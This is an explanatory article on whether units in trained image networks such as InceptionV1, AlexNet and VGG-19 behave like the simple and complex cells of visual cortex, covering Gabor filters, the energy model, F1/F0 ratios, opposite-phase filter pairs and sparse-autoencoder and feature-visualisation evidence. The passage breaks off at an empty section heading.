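# Do units in artificial vision networks resemble the simple and complex cells of visual cortex?

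## Simple cells, complex cells and the units of an image network

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons respond to edges and bars at one particular orientation, and physiologists have long sorted these neurons into two types. A simple cell responds only when the edge falls at the right place within its receptive field, the patch of the visual field that affects its firing. A complex cell responds to an edge at its preferred orientation almost anywhere in that patch. Artificial neural networks that learn to classify photographs develop similar units (artificial neurons). Researchers who catalogued the early units of InceptionV1, an image-classification network from Google, found some in its second layer that respond to an edge largely regardless of its exact position or which side of it is dark. They likened these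 units to complex cells.

The comparison interests people largely because nobody designed those units by hand. But researchers have measured and modeled complex cells for sixty years, and whether a network unit counts as one depends on which of those measurements and models it is compared with.

### What Hubel and Wiesel found

The distinction between simple and complex cells comes from Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962). They recorded from 303 neurons in anaesthetised cats while shining spots, slits and edges of light on a screen, and classed 233 of the cells as simple. A simple cell's receptive field has excitatory regions, where light raises the cell's firing, and inhibitory regions, where light suppresses it. The regions lie side by side with straight borders between them. Filling more of one region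 with light strengthens its effect, but lighting both kinds of region at once cancels the effect, so diffuse light does almost nothing. From a map of these regions, Hubel and Wiesel could usually predict, at least qualitatively, how the cell would respond to a bar or an edge. Orientation was critical, and tilting a bar more than 5 to 10 degrees from the preferred orientation greatly reduced or abolished the response of a typical bar-selective cell.

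This kind of mapping failed for the other 70 cells. Small spots had no effect, or gave mixed responses all over the field, but these cells were just as selective for orientation. One fired vigorously to a black horizontal bar anywhere in a field 5 degrees of visual angle across, and stopped when the bar was tilted by more than 10 degrees. Another responded to a vertical edge anywhere along a stretch of 16 degrees of visual angle. It fired when the light came on if the bright side was on the left, and when the light went off if the bright side was on the right. Its response therefore depended on the edge's polarity but not its position, a combination that the standard model of complex cells leaves out.

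Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell collects input from several simple cells that have the same preferred orientation but staggered receptive fields. An edge anywhere in the combined area excites at least one of the simple cells, which is enough to drive the complex cell. Later authors usually say that the simple cells differ in phase, meaning the position of the light and dark bars within the receptive field. For a striped pattern the two descriptions are nearly equivalent, because sliding a receptive field sideways by a quarter of the stripes' period changes its phase by 90 degrees.

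The scheme rested on indirect evidence: the similarity between simple and complex fields, and the discovery that cells with the same preferred orientation lie together in columns running through the cortex. Hubel and Wiesel called their wiring diagrams "obviously tentative". They also cautioned that they had studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and that some of these might have shown complex properties if studied more closely.

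### The Gabor function

A simple cell behaves, roughly, as a linear filter. It multiplies the brightness at each point of its receptive field by a weight, positive in excitatory regions and negative in inhibitory ones, and adds up the results. Mély and Serre, in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, give the usual formula for the weights, a two-dimensional Gabor function:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{u^2 + \gamma^2 v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi u}{\lambda} + \varphi\right)$$

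$$u = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad v = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$$

The cosine term is a grating, a repeating pattern of light and dark stripes. The exponential term is a Gaussian window that fades the grating out away from the centre. Five parameters fix the shape:

- $\theta$ is the orientation. It rotates the coordinates so that $u$ runs across the stripes and $v$ runs along them.
- $\lambda$ is the wavelength, the distance from one light stripe to the next.
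- $\sigma$ is the width of the window, measured across the stripes.
- $\gamma$ is the aspect ratio. When it is below 1, the window is longer along the stripes than across them.
- $\varphi$ is the phase, which slides the stripes under the fixed window. At 0 degrees a light stripe sits in the middle with a dark one on either side, and the filter suits a bar. At 90 degrees the border between light and dark runs through the middle, and the filter suits an edge.

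*Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) includes filters with a round window, $\sigma$ of 2.2 pixels and $\lambda$ of 5.66 pixels. Half a wavelength from the centre, where a bar filter's dark flanks peak, the window is at about 44 per cent of full strength. A whole wavelength from the centre, it is below 4 per cent, so the next pair of light stripes is very faint.

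The Gabor function describes simple cells well, and Mély and Serre note that derivatives of a Gaussian also fit them very well. Neither formula is a complete model of a cell, because a weighted sum can be negative, unlike a firing rate. Models therefore add a step after the filter, the simplest being rectification, which sets every negative output to zero.

### The energy model

No single linear filter can act as a complex cell, because its output swings between positive and negative as a grating moves past. *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion* (Adelson and Bergen, 1985) solves this problem by using two filters. These filters extend over time as well as space because the paper models motion, but the same arithmetic works on a still image.

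Take two Gabor filters that are alike except for a phase difference of 90 degrees. This is a quadrature pair. Show them a grating with their preferred orientation and wavelength, and write $\psi$ for its phase. To a very good approximation one filter's output is $A\cos\psi$ and the other's is $A\sin\psi$, where $A$ depends on the contrast of the grating and the strength of the filters. Now square both and add:

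$$E = (A\cos\psi)^2 + (A\sin\psi)^2 = A^2(\cos^2\psi + \sin^2\psi) = A^2$$

The total response does not depend on the phase $\psi$. The cosine filter supplies all of it at $\psi = 0$ and three quarters of it at 30 degrees, and the sine filter supplies all of it at 90 degrees. A drifting grating therefore produces a steady output, and Adelson and Bergen noted that many complex cells behave this way. Swapping light and dark also leaves the response unchanged, because it only reverses the sign of each filter's output, and squaring removes the sign. The model is still selective for orientation and wavelength, because a grating that matches the filters poorly produces little output from either.

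The energy model squares the signed outputs of its filters, but neurons cannot fire at negative rates. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* (Lian, Almasi and colleagues, 2021) shows the equivalent circuit, in which four simple cells with phases 90 degrees apart feed one complex cell. Two rectified cells of opposite sign can represent the output of one signed filter, since only one of them is active at any moment. Read this way, the energy model is a neat example of Hubel and Wiesel's pooling.

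The squaring still matters, because without it the four rectified outputs sum to $A(|\cos\psi| + |\sin\psi|)$, which varies between $A$ and $1.41A$ as the phase changes. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues simulated a Hubel-and-Wiesel pool with some variability in its weights and phases. Its response also fluctuated, but stayed above 80 per cent of the maximum at every phase. A handful of rectified filters is therefore enough for approximate phase invariance. Real complex cells are often only approximately invariant too, and according to Lian and colleagues only a subset of them fit the energy model.

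### The F1/F0 ratio

Hubel and Wiesel sorted cells by hand, from maps and trial stimuli. The usual quantitative test uses a drifting grating, whose phase at the receptive field advances steadily through a full cycle. De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982), in *Spatial Frequency Selectivity of Cells in Macaque Visual Cortex*, applied it to 343 cells. They counted each cell's spikes in short time bins over one cycle of the grating, averaged the counts over repeated presentations, and took the Fourier transform of the curve. This gives the mean firing rate, F0, and the amplitude of the response at the grating's drift frequency, F1. They subtracted the values recorded with no pattern on the screen and divided F1 by F0.

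A simple cell fires as a light bar crosses its excitatory region and falls silent for the other half of the cycle, so F1 is large. A complex cell keeps firing at a raised rate, so most of its response is in F0. By convention, a cell is classed as simple if its F1/F0 ratio is above 1 and complex if it is below 1. An ideal simple cell with no background firing should produce the positive half of a sine wave. For a peak of 1, that curve has a mean of $1/\pi$ and a first harmonic of $1/2$, so the ratio is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. De Valois and colleagues found one cluster of cells around 1.57 and another around 0.5, with 61 per cent of the sample above 1. Physiologists have since argued over whether the two clusters reflect two distinct kinds of cell.

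The F1/F0 ratio depends somewhat on the choice of grating. De Valois and colleagues used the three spatial frequencies (stripe spacings) that produced the strongest responses in each cell. Mata and Ringach (2005), in *Spatial Overlap of ON and OFF Subregions*, tried 24 directions of drift at each of 10 spatial frequencies and kept the single best combination. The ratio also misses some variation, because F1 measures only modulation at the drift frequency, so judging how flat a response is requires looking at the whole curve. For example, the response of the unsquared pool of four filters described above dips by 29 per cent four times in every cycle, yet its F1/F0 ratio is exactly zero.

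### What an image network does to an image

An image network repeatedly applies a few operations to a grid of pixel values. The main one is convolution, which applies a small filter across the image, with the same weights at each position, and stores the results as a map. Each filter produces its own map, known as a channel, and a unit is one channel at one position. In AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, the first-layer filters cover 11 by 11 pixels and move across the image in steps of four (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2022, *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*). After convolution, a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map. Later layers apply further filters to the maps from earlier ones.

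Filtering and rectification correspond to the standard model of a simple cell, and pooling over neighbouring positions resembles Hubel and Wiesel's complex cell. The resemblance is partly inherited from the Neocognitron, the 1980 forerunner of these networks. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) recounts that the Neocognitron deliberately implemented Hubel and Wiesel's scheme. AlexNet also scales each response according to the activity of other channels, which *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) loosely matches to a form of suppression between V1 cells.

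The weights, by contrast, start out random. During training the network receives photographs with labels such as "tabby cat", and after each batch an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the classification error. Engineers choose the size of the filters, the steps and the pooling, but they do not program the network to look for edges, and nothing in the training objective refers to orientation or phase.

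### Equivariance and invariance

Because a channel uses the same weights everywhere, its map moves with the image. Shift a photograph eight pixels to the right, in a network whose filters move one pixel at a time, and the pattern of responses also shifts eight pixels to the right. This property is shift equivariance. It holds for any weights at all, including random ones. (In a network that moves in larger steps it holds exactly only for shifts that are a whole number of steps. Move an image by one pixel under AlexNet's four-pixel step, and the values in the map change as well.)

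Phase invariance is a property of a single unit, whose response hardly changes as a grating moves. Convolution does not guarantee this. If an edge excites a unit in the first layer and then moves eight pixels to the right, that unit stops responding and the unit eight pixels to its right responds instead. The channel's maximum response stays the same, so someone who looked only at that maximum might conclude that the channel contains complex cells, even though every unit in it is behaving as a simple cell. Adelson and Bergen distinguished the two levels by using "unit" for a detector at one position and "channel" for an array of detectors across the visual field.

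Cadena and colleagues also note that if images are synthesised to maximise the response of a whole map, shift invariance follows automatically and is not evidence about the individual units. They therefore tested single units in a network called VGG-19. For each unit, they searched for a set of images that differed from one another as much as possible while still driving the unit to at least 90 per cent of its maximum on average. All 256 units in one of the middle layers tolerated more variety than units in a copy of the network with random weights. This is good evidence that training produced the extra tolerance, although the measure includes tolerance to any change in the image, not just to changes in phase.

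Pooling makes the distinction harder to draw because it gives a unit some phase tolerance by design. Neighbouring units a quarter of a wavelength apart respond to the same grating at phases 90 degrees apart, so the largest response among neighbours is close to the largest response across phases. Leterme and colleagues proved that for some Gabor-like filters, max pooling approximates the square root of the energy model's output. The approximation holds only for certain combinations of frequency and orientation. With a four-pixel step, for instance, a filter whose vertical stripes repeat every four pixels samples the grating at the same phase at every position along a row, so pooling adds no phase tolerance. The phase tolerance of a unit above a pooling step may therefore come from the network's design, from training, or from both.

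### Looking, responding and computing alike

A network unit could resemble a V1 cell in at least three ways. Its filter, or the image that excites it most, could have the form of a V1 receptive field. It could respond to the same gratings as a V1 cell does, with similar tuning and a similar F1/F0 ratio. It could also produce those responses through the same sequence of operations.

A cell's preferred image may not show whether the cell is simple or complex. When Cadena and colleagues searched for the image that most excited their simulated complex cell, most of the searches ended at the same single Gabor patch, which is also the kind of image that best excites a simple cell. A flat response to phase doesn't identify the mechanism either, since a quadrature pair, a looser pool of simple cells and a max over neighbouring positions can all produce one. The mechanism in the cortex is still unsettled.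 Lian and colleagues describe Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy alongside parallel models, in which complex cells get their input directly from the thalamus (the relay between eye and cortex), and recurrent models, in which cortical cells mostly drive one another. Researchers have less need to infer an artificial network's wiring from its responses, because every connection is stored as a number that anyone with the model can read.

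## What the weights of image networks show

The first layer of an image network is the easiest to interpret because its weights apply directly to pixels. Each filter is a small grid of weights on the red, green and blue values of the image, so it can be displayed as a small colour picture. The classic example is AlexNet, trained in 2012 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Many of its first-layer filters became striped patches, each with its own orientation. Leterme and colleagues point out that the Fourier spectrum of such a filter consists roughly of two bright spots placed symmetrically about the origin. A grating seen through a window should have the same kind of spectrum.

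Not every filter looks like this. In the companion paper *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022), Leterme, Polisano and colleagues treated 32 of the 64 first-layer filters in their version of AlexNet as Gabor-like, and 24 of 64 in ResNet-34, a later and deeper network. They set these numbers by hand, but then rebuilt both networks with that many filters restricted to colourless, Gabor-like shapes of preset orientation and frequency. The rebuilt AlexNet misclassified 44.9 per cent of test images, against 45.3 per cent for the original. ResNet-34 also lost no accuracy (27.4 against 27.6 per cent). The Gabor-like shapes evidently worked as well for classification as the filters they replaced.

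Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, trained a small network on greyscale photographs and fitted a Gabor function to each of its 64 main early filters. The 48 best-fitting filters had an average correlation of 0.93 with their Gabor functions, so the functions account for about 86 per cent of the variation in the weights. The remaining filters fitted less well, and some resembled neither a Gabor function nor a plain blob. The 48 included both bar-like and edge-like phases, with orientations spread fairly evenly in each group. The network therefore had the filters needed for a quadrature pair, though its later layers may or may not have combined them that way.

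In 2020, researchers inspected InceptionV1 more thoroughly, sorting all 1,056 channels in its first five layers, which they called neurons, into families according to what seemed to excite them. The first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, which respond where one colour borders a nearly complementary one. The researchers had seen the same two families in the first layer of every vision model they had examined, but they called InceptionV1's versions "messy". They suspected that the training signal had reached the early layers poorly, because the network predates some techniques that make deep networks easier to train, but they could not confirm this.

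### The complex Gabor circuit

The units that the cataloguers likened to complex cells belong to a second-layer family they named complex Gabors. The same layer contains colour-contrast detectors that are more tolerant than those in the first layer, units that respond to a wider range of orientations, and units that prefer coarser patterns.

The wiring is unusually simple. According to *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet, the first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which move across the image two pixels at a time. A max-pooling step follows, and then the 64 filters of the second layer, each of which covers only one position. This is a 1x1 convolution. A second-layer unit $k$ therefore combines 64 numbers, all from the same place in the image:

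$$r_k = \max\left(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c=1}^{64} w_{kc}\,p_c\right)$$

Here $p_c$ is the pooled response of first-layer channel $c$ at that position, $w_{kc}$ is the weight on it, and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. Only one weight connects any two channels, so 64 weights and a bias describe how the unit combines its inputs. The unit's response depends on a patch of the image 11 pixels across, because the filter covers seven pixels and pooling over neighbouring positions adds two more on each side.

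A complex Gabor unit has positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including filters that are negatives of each other, with light and dark reversed. The researchers who catalogued these units considered the reversed filters the most important part of the circuit, because a single Gabor filter detects edges only at some offsets and its negative detects them at offsets the first one misses. They reported that Gabor filters in InceptionV1 and other vision models almost always come in such pairs.

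This is close to Hubel and Wiesel's pooling scheme. The circuit's degree of phase invariance depends on the phases of its input filters.

### What a reversed pair does to a grating

Leave pooling aside for the moment, and suppose that a grating with phase $\varphi$ drifts past a filter whose output is $\cos\varphi$. After rectification the response is $\max(0,\cos\varphi)$. It is silent for half of every cycle, and its F1/F0 ratio is about 1.57, the value for an ideal simple cell. A filter with the opposite weights responds during the other half. Adding the two gives

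$$\max(0,\cos\varphi)+\max(0,-\cos\varphi)=|\cos\varphi|$$

This sum repeats every half cycle, so it has no component at the drift frequency and its F1/F0 ratio is 0. By the standard test it is maximally complex, yet its response falls to zero at phases of 90 and 270 degrees. The response varies at twice the drift frequency, and the amplitude at that frequency is two thirds of the mean response.

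The pair doesn't even need to be balanced. If the reversed filter has a weight $w$ relative to its partner, the ratio is

$$\frac{F_1}{F_0}=\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{1-w}{1+w}$$

which drops below 1 once $w$ exceeds about 0.22. A unit that responds to one polarity four times as strongly as to the other would still count as complex.

The unit needs filters with intermediate phases to respond at every phase, as in the earlier pool of four rectified filters, whose sum varies only between 1 and 1.41. Reversed pairs alone therefore make a unit's response independent of contrast polarity but not of phase. The catalogue's complex Gabor units each draw on several filters, so some units may well include the intermediate phases, but similar orientation and reversed polarity do not guarantee that they do.

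The bias matters as well. With a bias of $-1$, the four-filter unit's response runs from 0 to 0.41 and reaches zero four times in each cycle. A diagram that shows only the largest weights omits the bias, so it can make a strongly modulated unit look like a good complex cell.

### What pooling adds

The pooling step before the second layer also provides some phase tolerance. Each pooled value is the largest response in a three-by-three block of neighbouring positions, spaced two pixels apart. Leterme and colleagues show that rectifying before or after this step gives the same result, so the calculation can start with unrectified cosines.

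For vertical stripes that repeat every six pixels, moving up or down a row doesn't change the filter's response, but moving two pixels sideways shifts the phase by 120 degrees. The pooled value is therefore the largest of three cosines 120 degrees apart, which never falls below half its maximum. For stripes that repeat every four pixels, neighbouring positions are 180 degrees apart, so pooling one filter gives $|\cos\varphi|$, the same as a reversed pair without pooling. The table also covers a reversed pair whose members are each pooled before the second layer adds them.

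| Stripe spacing | One filter after pooling | Reversed pair after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 6 pixels | 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1.73 |
| 8 pixels | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |

With a six-pixel grating, the pooled pair's response varies by only 13 per cent, less than the four-filter sum does without pooling. With a four-pixel grating, it still drops to zero twice a cycle, because pooling only duplicates what the reversed filter already provides. The approximation that Leterme and colleagues proved also requires the window to extend at least half a wavelength to each side. By their measure, InceptionV1's window extends three pixels each way, enough for stripes up to six pixels apart, but the approximation fails at some frequencies, including that of the four-pixel grating.

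A single pooled filter has an F1/F0 ratio of 0 for gratings with spacings of four and six pixels, and about 0.33 for a spacing of eight. A second-layer unit that copied one Gabor channel would therefore count as complex for all three gratings without having learned to combine phases. So a low ratio in this layer is weak evidence that training has built a complex cell.

The reversed filters matter more for isolated edges than for gratings. Swapping light and dark in a grating is the same as sliding it by half a cycle, so a unit that pools one filter over positions can respond to both versions. Sliding an edge that is bright on the left never makes it bright on the right, and a pooled edge filter responds only weakly to the opposite polarity, through its side lobes. A unit that responds equally to both polarities of an edge therefore needs input from both kinds of filter, which supports the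 cataloguers' emphasis on the reversed pairs.

### Opposite-phase pairs in other networks

Shang, Sohn and colleagues found independent evidence for the pairs four years before the catalogue, in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016). They scaled every filter in AlexNet to the same length and searched the rest of its layer for the filter most nearly opposite to it. They scored each match by cosine similarity, which is $-1$ for exact negatives and 0 for unrelated filters. In the first layer the scores clustered well below zero, while random filters scored only slightly below it, and the effect weakened with each later layer.

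They proposed that rectification causes the pairing. A ReLU discards negative outputs, so a network that needs to know about both polarities must learn the same filter twice. To test this they built a replacement, the concatenated ReLU or CReLU, which passes on the positive and negative parts of each output separately:

$$x \mapsto \bigl(\max(0,x),\ \max(0,-x)\bigr)$$

When the first four layers of an ImageNet network used CReLU, the opposite-polarity pairs disappeared, and the similarity scores in those layers matched those of random filters. This is stronger evidence than the original observation, because CReLU supplies the second polarity automatically, which removes the apparent reason to learn it. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the CReLU network had a different design from AlexNet.

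Shang and colleagues also tried a rectifier that outputs the absolute value of each filter's response, the same $|\cos\varphi|$ that an equal reversed pair produces. It gave an ImageNet error of 41.1 per cent when used in the first four layers, against 41.8 for ordinary ReLU and 39.8 for CReLU, but the error rose to 43.3 per cent when it was used in the first nine. CReLU has an advantage in this comparison because it passes on twice as many outputs, but the pattern suggests that a network does better when at least some units preserve polarity.

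The weights leading out of a CReLU layer support the same conclusion. If every unit in the next layer ignored polarity, it would give equal weight to the positive and negative halves of a filter's output, and the correlation between the two sets of weights across the layer would be 1. For the first layer of one ImageNet model, the correlation averaged 0.37, compared with 0.17 for halves of different filters. Some units in the next layer may combine the two polarities much as a complex Gabor unit does, but most of the first layer's output evidently goes to units that treat them differently.

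The similarity score detects only pairs of filters that are 180 degrees apart in phase. Filters in a quadrature pair, which are 90 degrees apart, have a cosine similarity of zero, the same as two unrelated filters. The study therefore does not show whether networks also learn the intermediate phases that a full energy model needs.

### Other architectures and other kinds of training

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, put a number on how alike first layers are. They computed how strongly a layer's filters, taken together, respond to each of the main patterns of variation in small image patches. These patterns run from coarse to fine, so the result is roughly a profile of sensitivity to spatial frequency. They then correlated the profiles of different networks:

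| Networks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| VGG-11 from different random starting weights | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | 0.80 to 0.92 |
| VGG-11 trained on true labels and on random labels | 0.90 to 0.96 |

Trained profiles peaked at intermediate frequencies and had almost no correlation with those of the starting weights. Training pushes the first layer towards the same band of frequencies each time, even when the labels are meaningless. But the measure is weak evidence about the shape of individual filters, because it stays the same if one replaces the filters with suitable mixtures of themselves, and a mixture of Gabor filters at several orientations need not look like one.

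The random-label result makes it plausible that self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, develop a similar frequency preference. This is an inference, because a network trained on random labels is still learning to classify. The evidence applies even less directly to vision transformers. They also begin with learned linear filters on pixels, but a standard one cuts the image into separate square patches and applies each filter once per patch. Without overlapping positions to pool over, it would have to combine different filters to get any phase tolerance. The correlations between VGG and ResNet don't show whether a vision transformer learns Gabor-like filters.

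*Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) reports that an adjustable striped function fits the filters well at every layer of AlexNet, and better in later layers. But later filters operate on the output of earlier layers, so an oriented pattern in their weights does not imply a preference for oriented edges in the image. Several of the later filters are also only three by three, and the function can easily match nine numbers, which may explain part of the improvement.

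### How firm the categories are

The label "complex Gabor" is based largely on visual inspection. For each channel, the researchers looked at a feature visualisation (an image synthesised to excite it strongly), photographs that activated it, and its connections to the layers before and after. They then grouped the channels that seemed alike. They described these families as ad hoc and suspected that some reflect real divisions in the network while others are merely convenient. They spent only a few minutes on many of the units, though a few became the subject of whole articles.

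Feature visualisation is also a poor guide to invariance, since simple and complex cells can share a preferred image, as in Cadena and colleagues' simulation. The researchers who catalogued the units treated these images as labels, much like variable names in a program, and did not claim that an image captures everything a unit does. The weights are better evidence for the complex Gabor family, because they include positive connections from filters of opposite polarity. These units therefore probably tolerate a change in polarity, but the connections do not show how much.

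Some channels fitted no family. Many of these respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has channels by assigning each feature to a combination of channels. If that is right, a catalogue of single channels will miss features that no channel represents on its own.

### What sparse autoencoders have changed

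Sparse autoencoders look for such combinations. Applied to one layer of an image network, the method takes the list $x$ of all channel responses at one position and approximates it as

$$x \approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, a particular mix of channels, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature at that position. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large feature strengths, so that only a few features are active at once. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on the five layers the catalogue covers. The one for the second layer had 256 features for 64 channels.

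The cataloguers had been unable to classify channel 44 in the second layer. The autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast, and complex Gabor patterns. Complex Gabor features therefore also occur outside the channel family of that name, mixed with unrelated features, so counting the family's channels would give a poor estimate of how much of the layer responds in this way. This mixing also complicates the comparison with single cells in V1, because the best match for a complex cell may be a direction across several channels.

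The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its sparsity penalty. In a later layer, the autoencoder split a channel that responds to two differently oriented curves into separate curve features, but also kept a double-curve feature. When Gorton raised the penalty, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew. This supports Gorton's earlier suspicion that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder. Gorton called the work "a very early report" and offered examples without trying to prove a general trend.

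Later experiments showed that many features in InceptionV1 spread across the parallel branches, with different filter sizes, into which the network splits from the fourth layer onwards. Gorton had at first assumed that each feature would stay within one branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of features that spread across layers and suggests automated methods for understanding the network as a whole. The complex Gabor units are less likely to be affected by the branch problem because they are in the second layer, before the split.

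Gorton also found that a popular copy of InceptionV1 behaved significantly differently from the original because of small discrepancies in its normalisation step, which scales responses according to the activity of other channels. Weight diagrams omit this step, so a complete list of connections does not fully determine what a unit will do.

Autoencoder features require the same caution as channels, and extra caution because autoencoders of this kind compute each feature with another weighted sum and rectification, in effect adding a layer. That layer could combine filters of different phases, making a feature phase-tolerant even if no single unit in the network is. Gorton drew tuning curves for the curve detectors, using synthetic curves of many orientations and sizes, but identified the complex Gabor features from photographs and synthesised images. The phase tolerance of these Gabor features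 remains unmeasured, although researchers have tested units in other networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, with gratings.

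## Testing network units with a physiologist's stimuli

Physiologists can rarely trace a neuron's connections while they record from it, so they infer what it does from the images that make it fire. Researchers can test a network unit in the same way, treating its output as a firing rate. This measures how much the unit's response changes with phase, which the wiring of the complex Gabor circuit leaves uncertain. The results can also be compared with decades of published measurements from V1.

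One can show a unit its preferred grating at a series of phases and calculate the F1/F0 ratio, but this ratio does not distinguish a reversed pair of filters from a true complex cell. Gratings also reveal tolerance only to the properties that the experimenter thought to vary. Cadena and colleagues avoided both problems by using an algorithm to find the stimuli.

### Searching for a set of images

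The usual search, activity maximisation, starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase a unit's output, while holding the image's contrast fixed. A simple cell's output depends on $w\cdot x$, the sum of the pixel values $x$ weighted by the cell's filter $w$. Among all images with the same contrast, this sum is largest when $x$ is a positive multiple of $w$, so the best image is a copy of the filter, which is a Gabor patch.

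A complex cell should have many best images. In the energy model, Gabor patches of every phase produce exactly the same response, so searches that start from different noise can end at different phases. But in a Hubel-and-Wiesel pool with slightly uneven weights, one phase produces a marginally stronger response than the others, and the search moves towards it. Four of six searches on the simulated pool ended at that phase, with the same kind of image that a simple cell prefers.

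Cadena and colleagues instead searched for a batch of images all at once, maximising

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n} y(x_i)+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i)+\lambda\min_{i\neq j}d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $y(x_i)$ is the unit's response to image $i$. $P(x_i)$ is the probability of that image under a separate model of natural images, and the weight $\alpha$ controls how strongly the search avoids unnatural patterns. The distance $d$ compares two images by the responses they produce in the preceding layer rather than by their pixels. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search favors images that are far apart by this measure.

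The last term uses the smallest distance between any two images because the average distance can be large even when some images are identical. The average phase difference between pairs is 108 degrees both for six Gabor patches spread evenly around the cycle and for two groups of three identical patches at opposite phases. The smallest difference is 60 degrees for the even spread and zero for the two groups.

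If $\lambda$ is too large, some images stop exciting the unit. Cadena and colleagues therefore tried a range of values and kept the largest at which the average response stayed above a threshold. They set the threshold at 80 per cent of the maximum for the simulated complex cell and 90 per cent for trained networks. On the simulated complex cell, the method recovered Gabor patches spaced evenly across all phases. The simulated simple cell gave a clearly different curve of response against diversity, as expected, because its response falls when the phase changes.

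### Invariance in VGG-19

VGG-19 is an image classifier built from small convolutional filters with occasional max pooling. The main test was on conv3_1, its fifth convolutional layer, which has 256 channels and comes after two pooling steps. The group had best predicted V1 recordings using layers around this depth.

Cadena and colleagues compared these units with those in the random-weight copy by measuring response and image distance relative to their values for the batch found without the diversity term. Adding that term at least doubled the smallest distance between images for every trained unit, and increased it up to 100-fold for some, while each unit kept more than 90 per cent of its response. This was not possible with the random units.

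The random copy has the same pooling steps, so pooling alone cannot explain the difference. But this doesn't prove that the network learned to combine filters of different phases. Pooling over positions can make a Gabor-like filter tolerant of phase, but should do much less for a random filter, which has no dominant stripe spacing. A network that learned good Gabor filters and relied on pooling for phase tolerance might therefore also beat its random copy.

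The 100-fold figure is also less dramatic than it sounds. When the ordinary search keeps returning nearly the same image, the starting distance is close to zero, so even a modest spread gives a large ratio.

### Texture detectors and complex cells

The image sets also show which changes have little effect on each unit's response. One unit in conv3_1 responds to a dark grid on a brighter background of any colour, regardless of the grid lines' position or orientation. Cadena and colleagues called units like this texture detectors. Another unit responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field. Moving the shape reduces the response, but changing its size or colour does not. They called units like this shape detectors.

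Two indices measure the difference. For the shift invariance index, the researchers synthesised an image twice as large as the unit's receptive field, optimised to maximise the unit's average response to crops from every position. The index is the average response to those crops divided by the average response to the diverse image set. For the linear combination index, they averaged each pair of images in the set (15 pairs for six images) pixel by pixel and restored the contrast. The index is the average response to these blends divided by the average response to the originals.

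A true complex cell should score high on both. Its ideal texture is a large grating, and each crop shows that grating at a different phase. Blending two gratings with phases $a$ and $b$ gives

$$\cos(u+a)+\cos(u+b)=2\cos\!\left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(u+\frac{a+b}{2}\right)$$

which is another grating with a phase midway between them. Once its contrast is restored, it should excite the cell as well as the originals did. (Opposite phases cancel, but this affects only three of the 15 pairs when six phases are evenly spaced.) Other types of unit should have different profiles:

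| Type of unit | Shift invariance | Linear combination |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | Low | High |
| Complex cell | High | High |
| Texture detector | High | Low |
| Shape detector | Low | High |

A texture detector responds weakly to blends because two overlaid grids no longer form a clean grid, but a simple cell responds strongly because it is nearly linear. If two images each produce 90 per cent of the maximum weighted sum, so does their average, and restoring the contrast can only increase it. A high linear combination index is therefore not enough to show that a unit tolerates changes in phase.

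The two indices were anticorrelated across a wide range of VGG-19's layers, most clearly in the third block, which includes conv3_1. Units that tolerated shifts tended to respond poorly to blends. Many of the network's phase-invariant units therefore resemble texture detectors more than classical complex cells. The grid detector also lacks orientation selectivity, one of the two defining properties of a complex cell. The anticorrelation is only a trend, so some units could still score high on both indices.

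The shape detectors might contain complex cells as parts. Cadena and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated corner detector that combines two energy models, one for a horizontal edge and one for a vertical edge. Either edge can move slightly without weakening the response, and the detector also responds to blends of its preferred images. If VGG-19's shape detectors work this way, some of the network's phase tolerance applies to individual parts of a larger pattern, and a search for units that behave like isolated complex cells would miss it.

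The same method gave a more familiar result for a three-layer network trained to predict how monkey V1 neurons respond to natural images. It found phase-selective and phase-invariant cells but no other kind of invariance. Cadena and colleagues concluded that V1 cells probably have no other major invariances. That conclusion depends on how well the network captured the neurons, because the method cannot find an invariance that the network failed to learn.

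### A different architecture, different units

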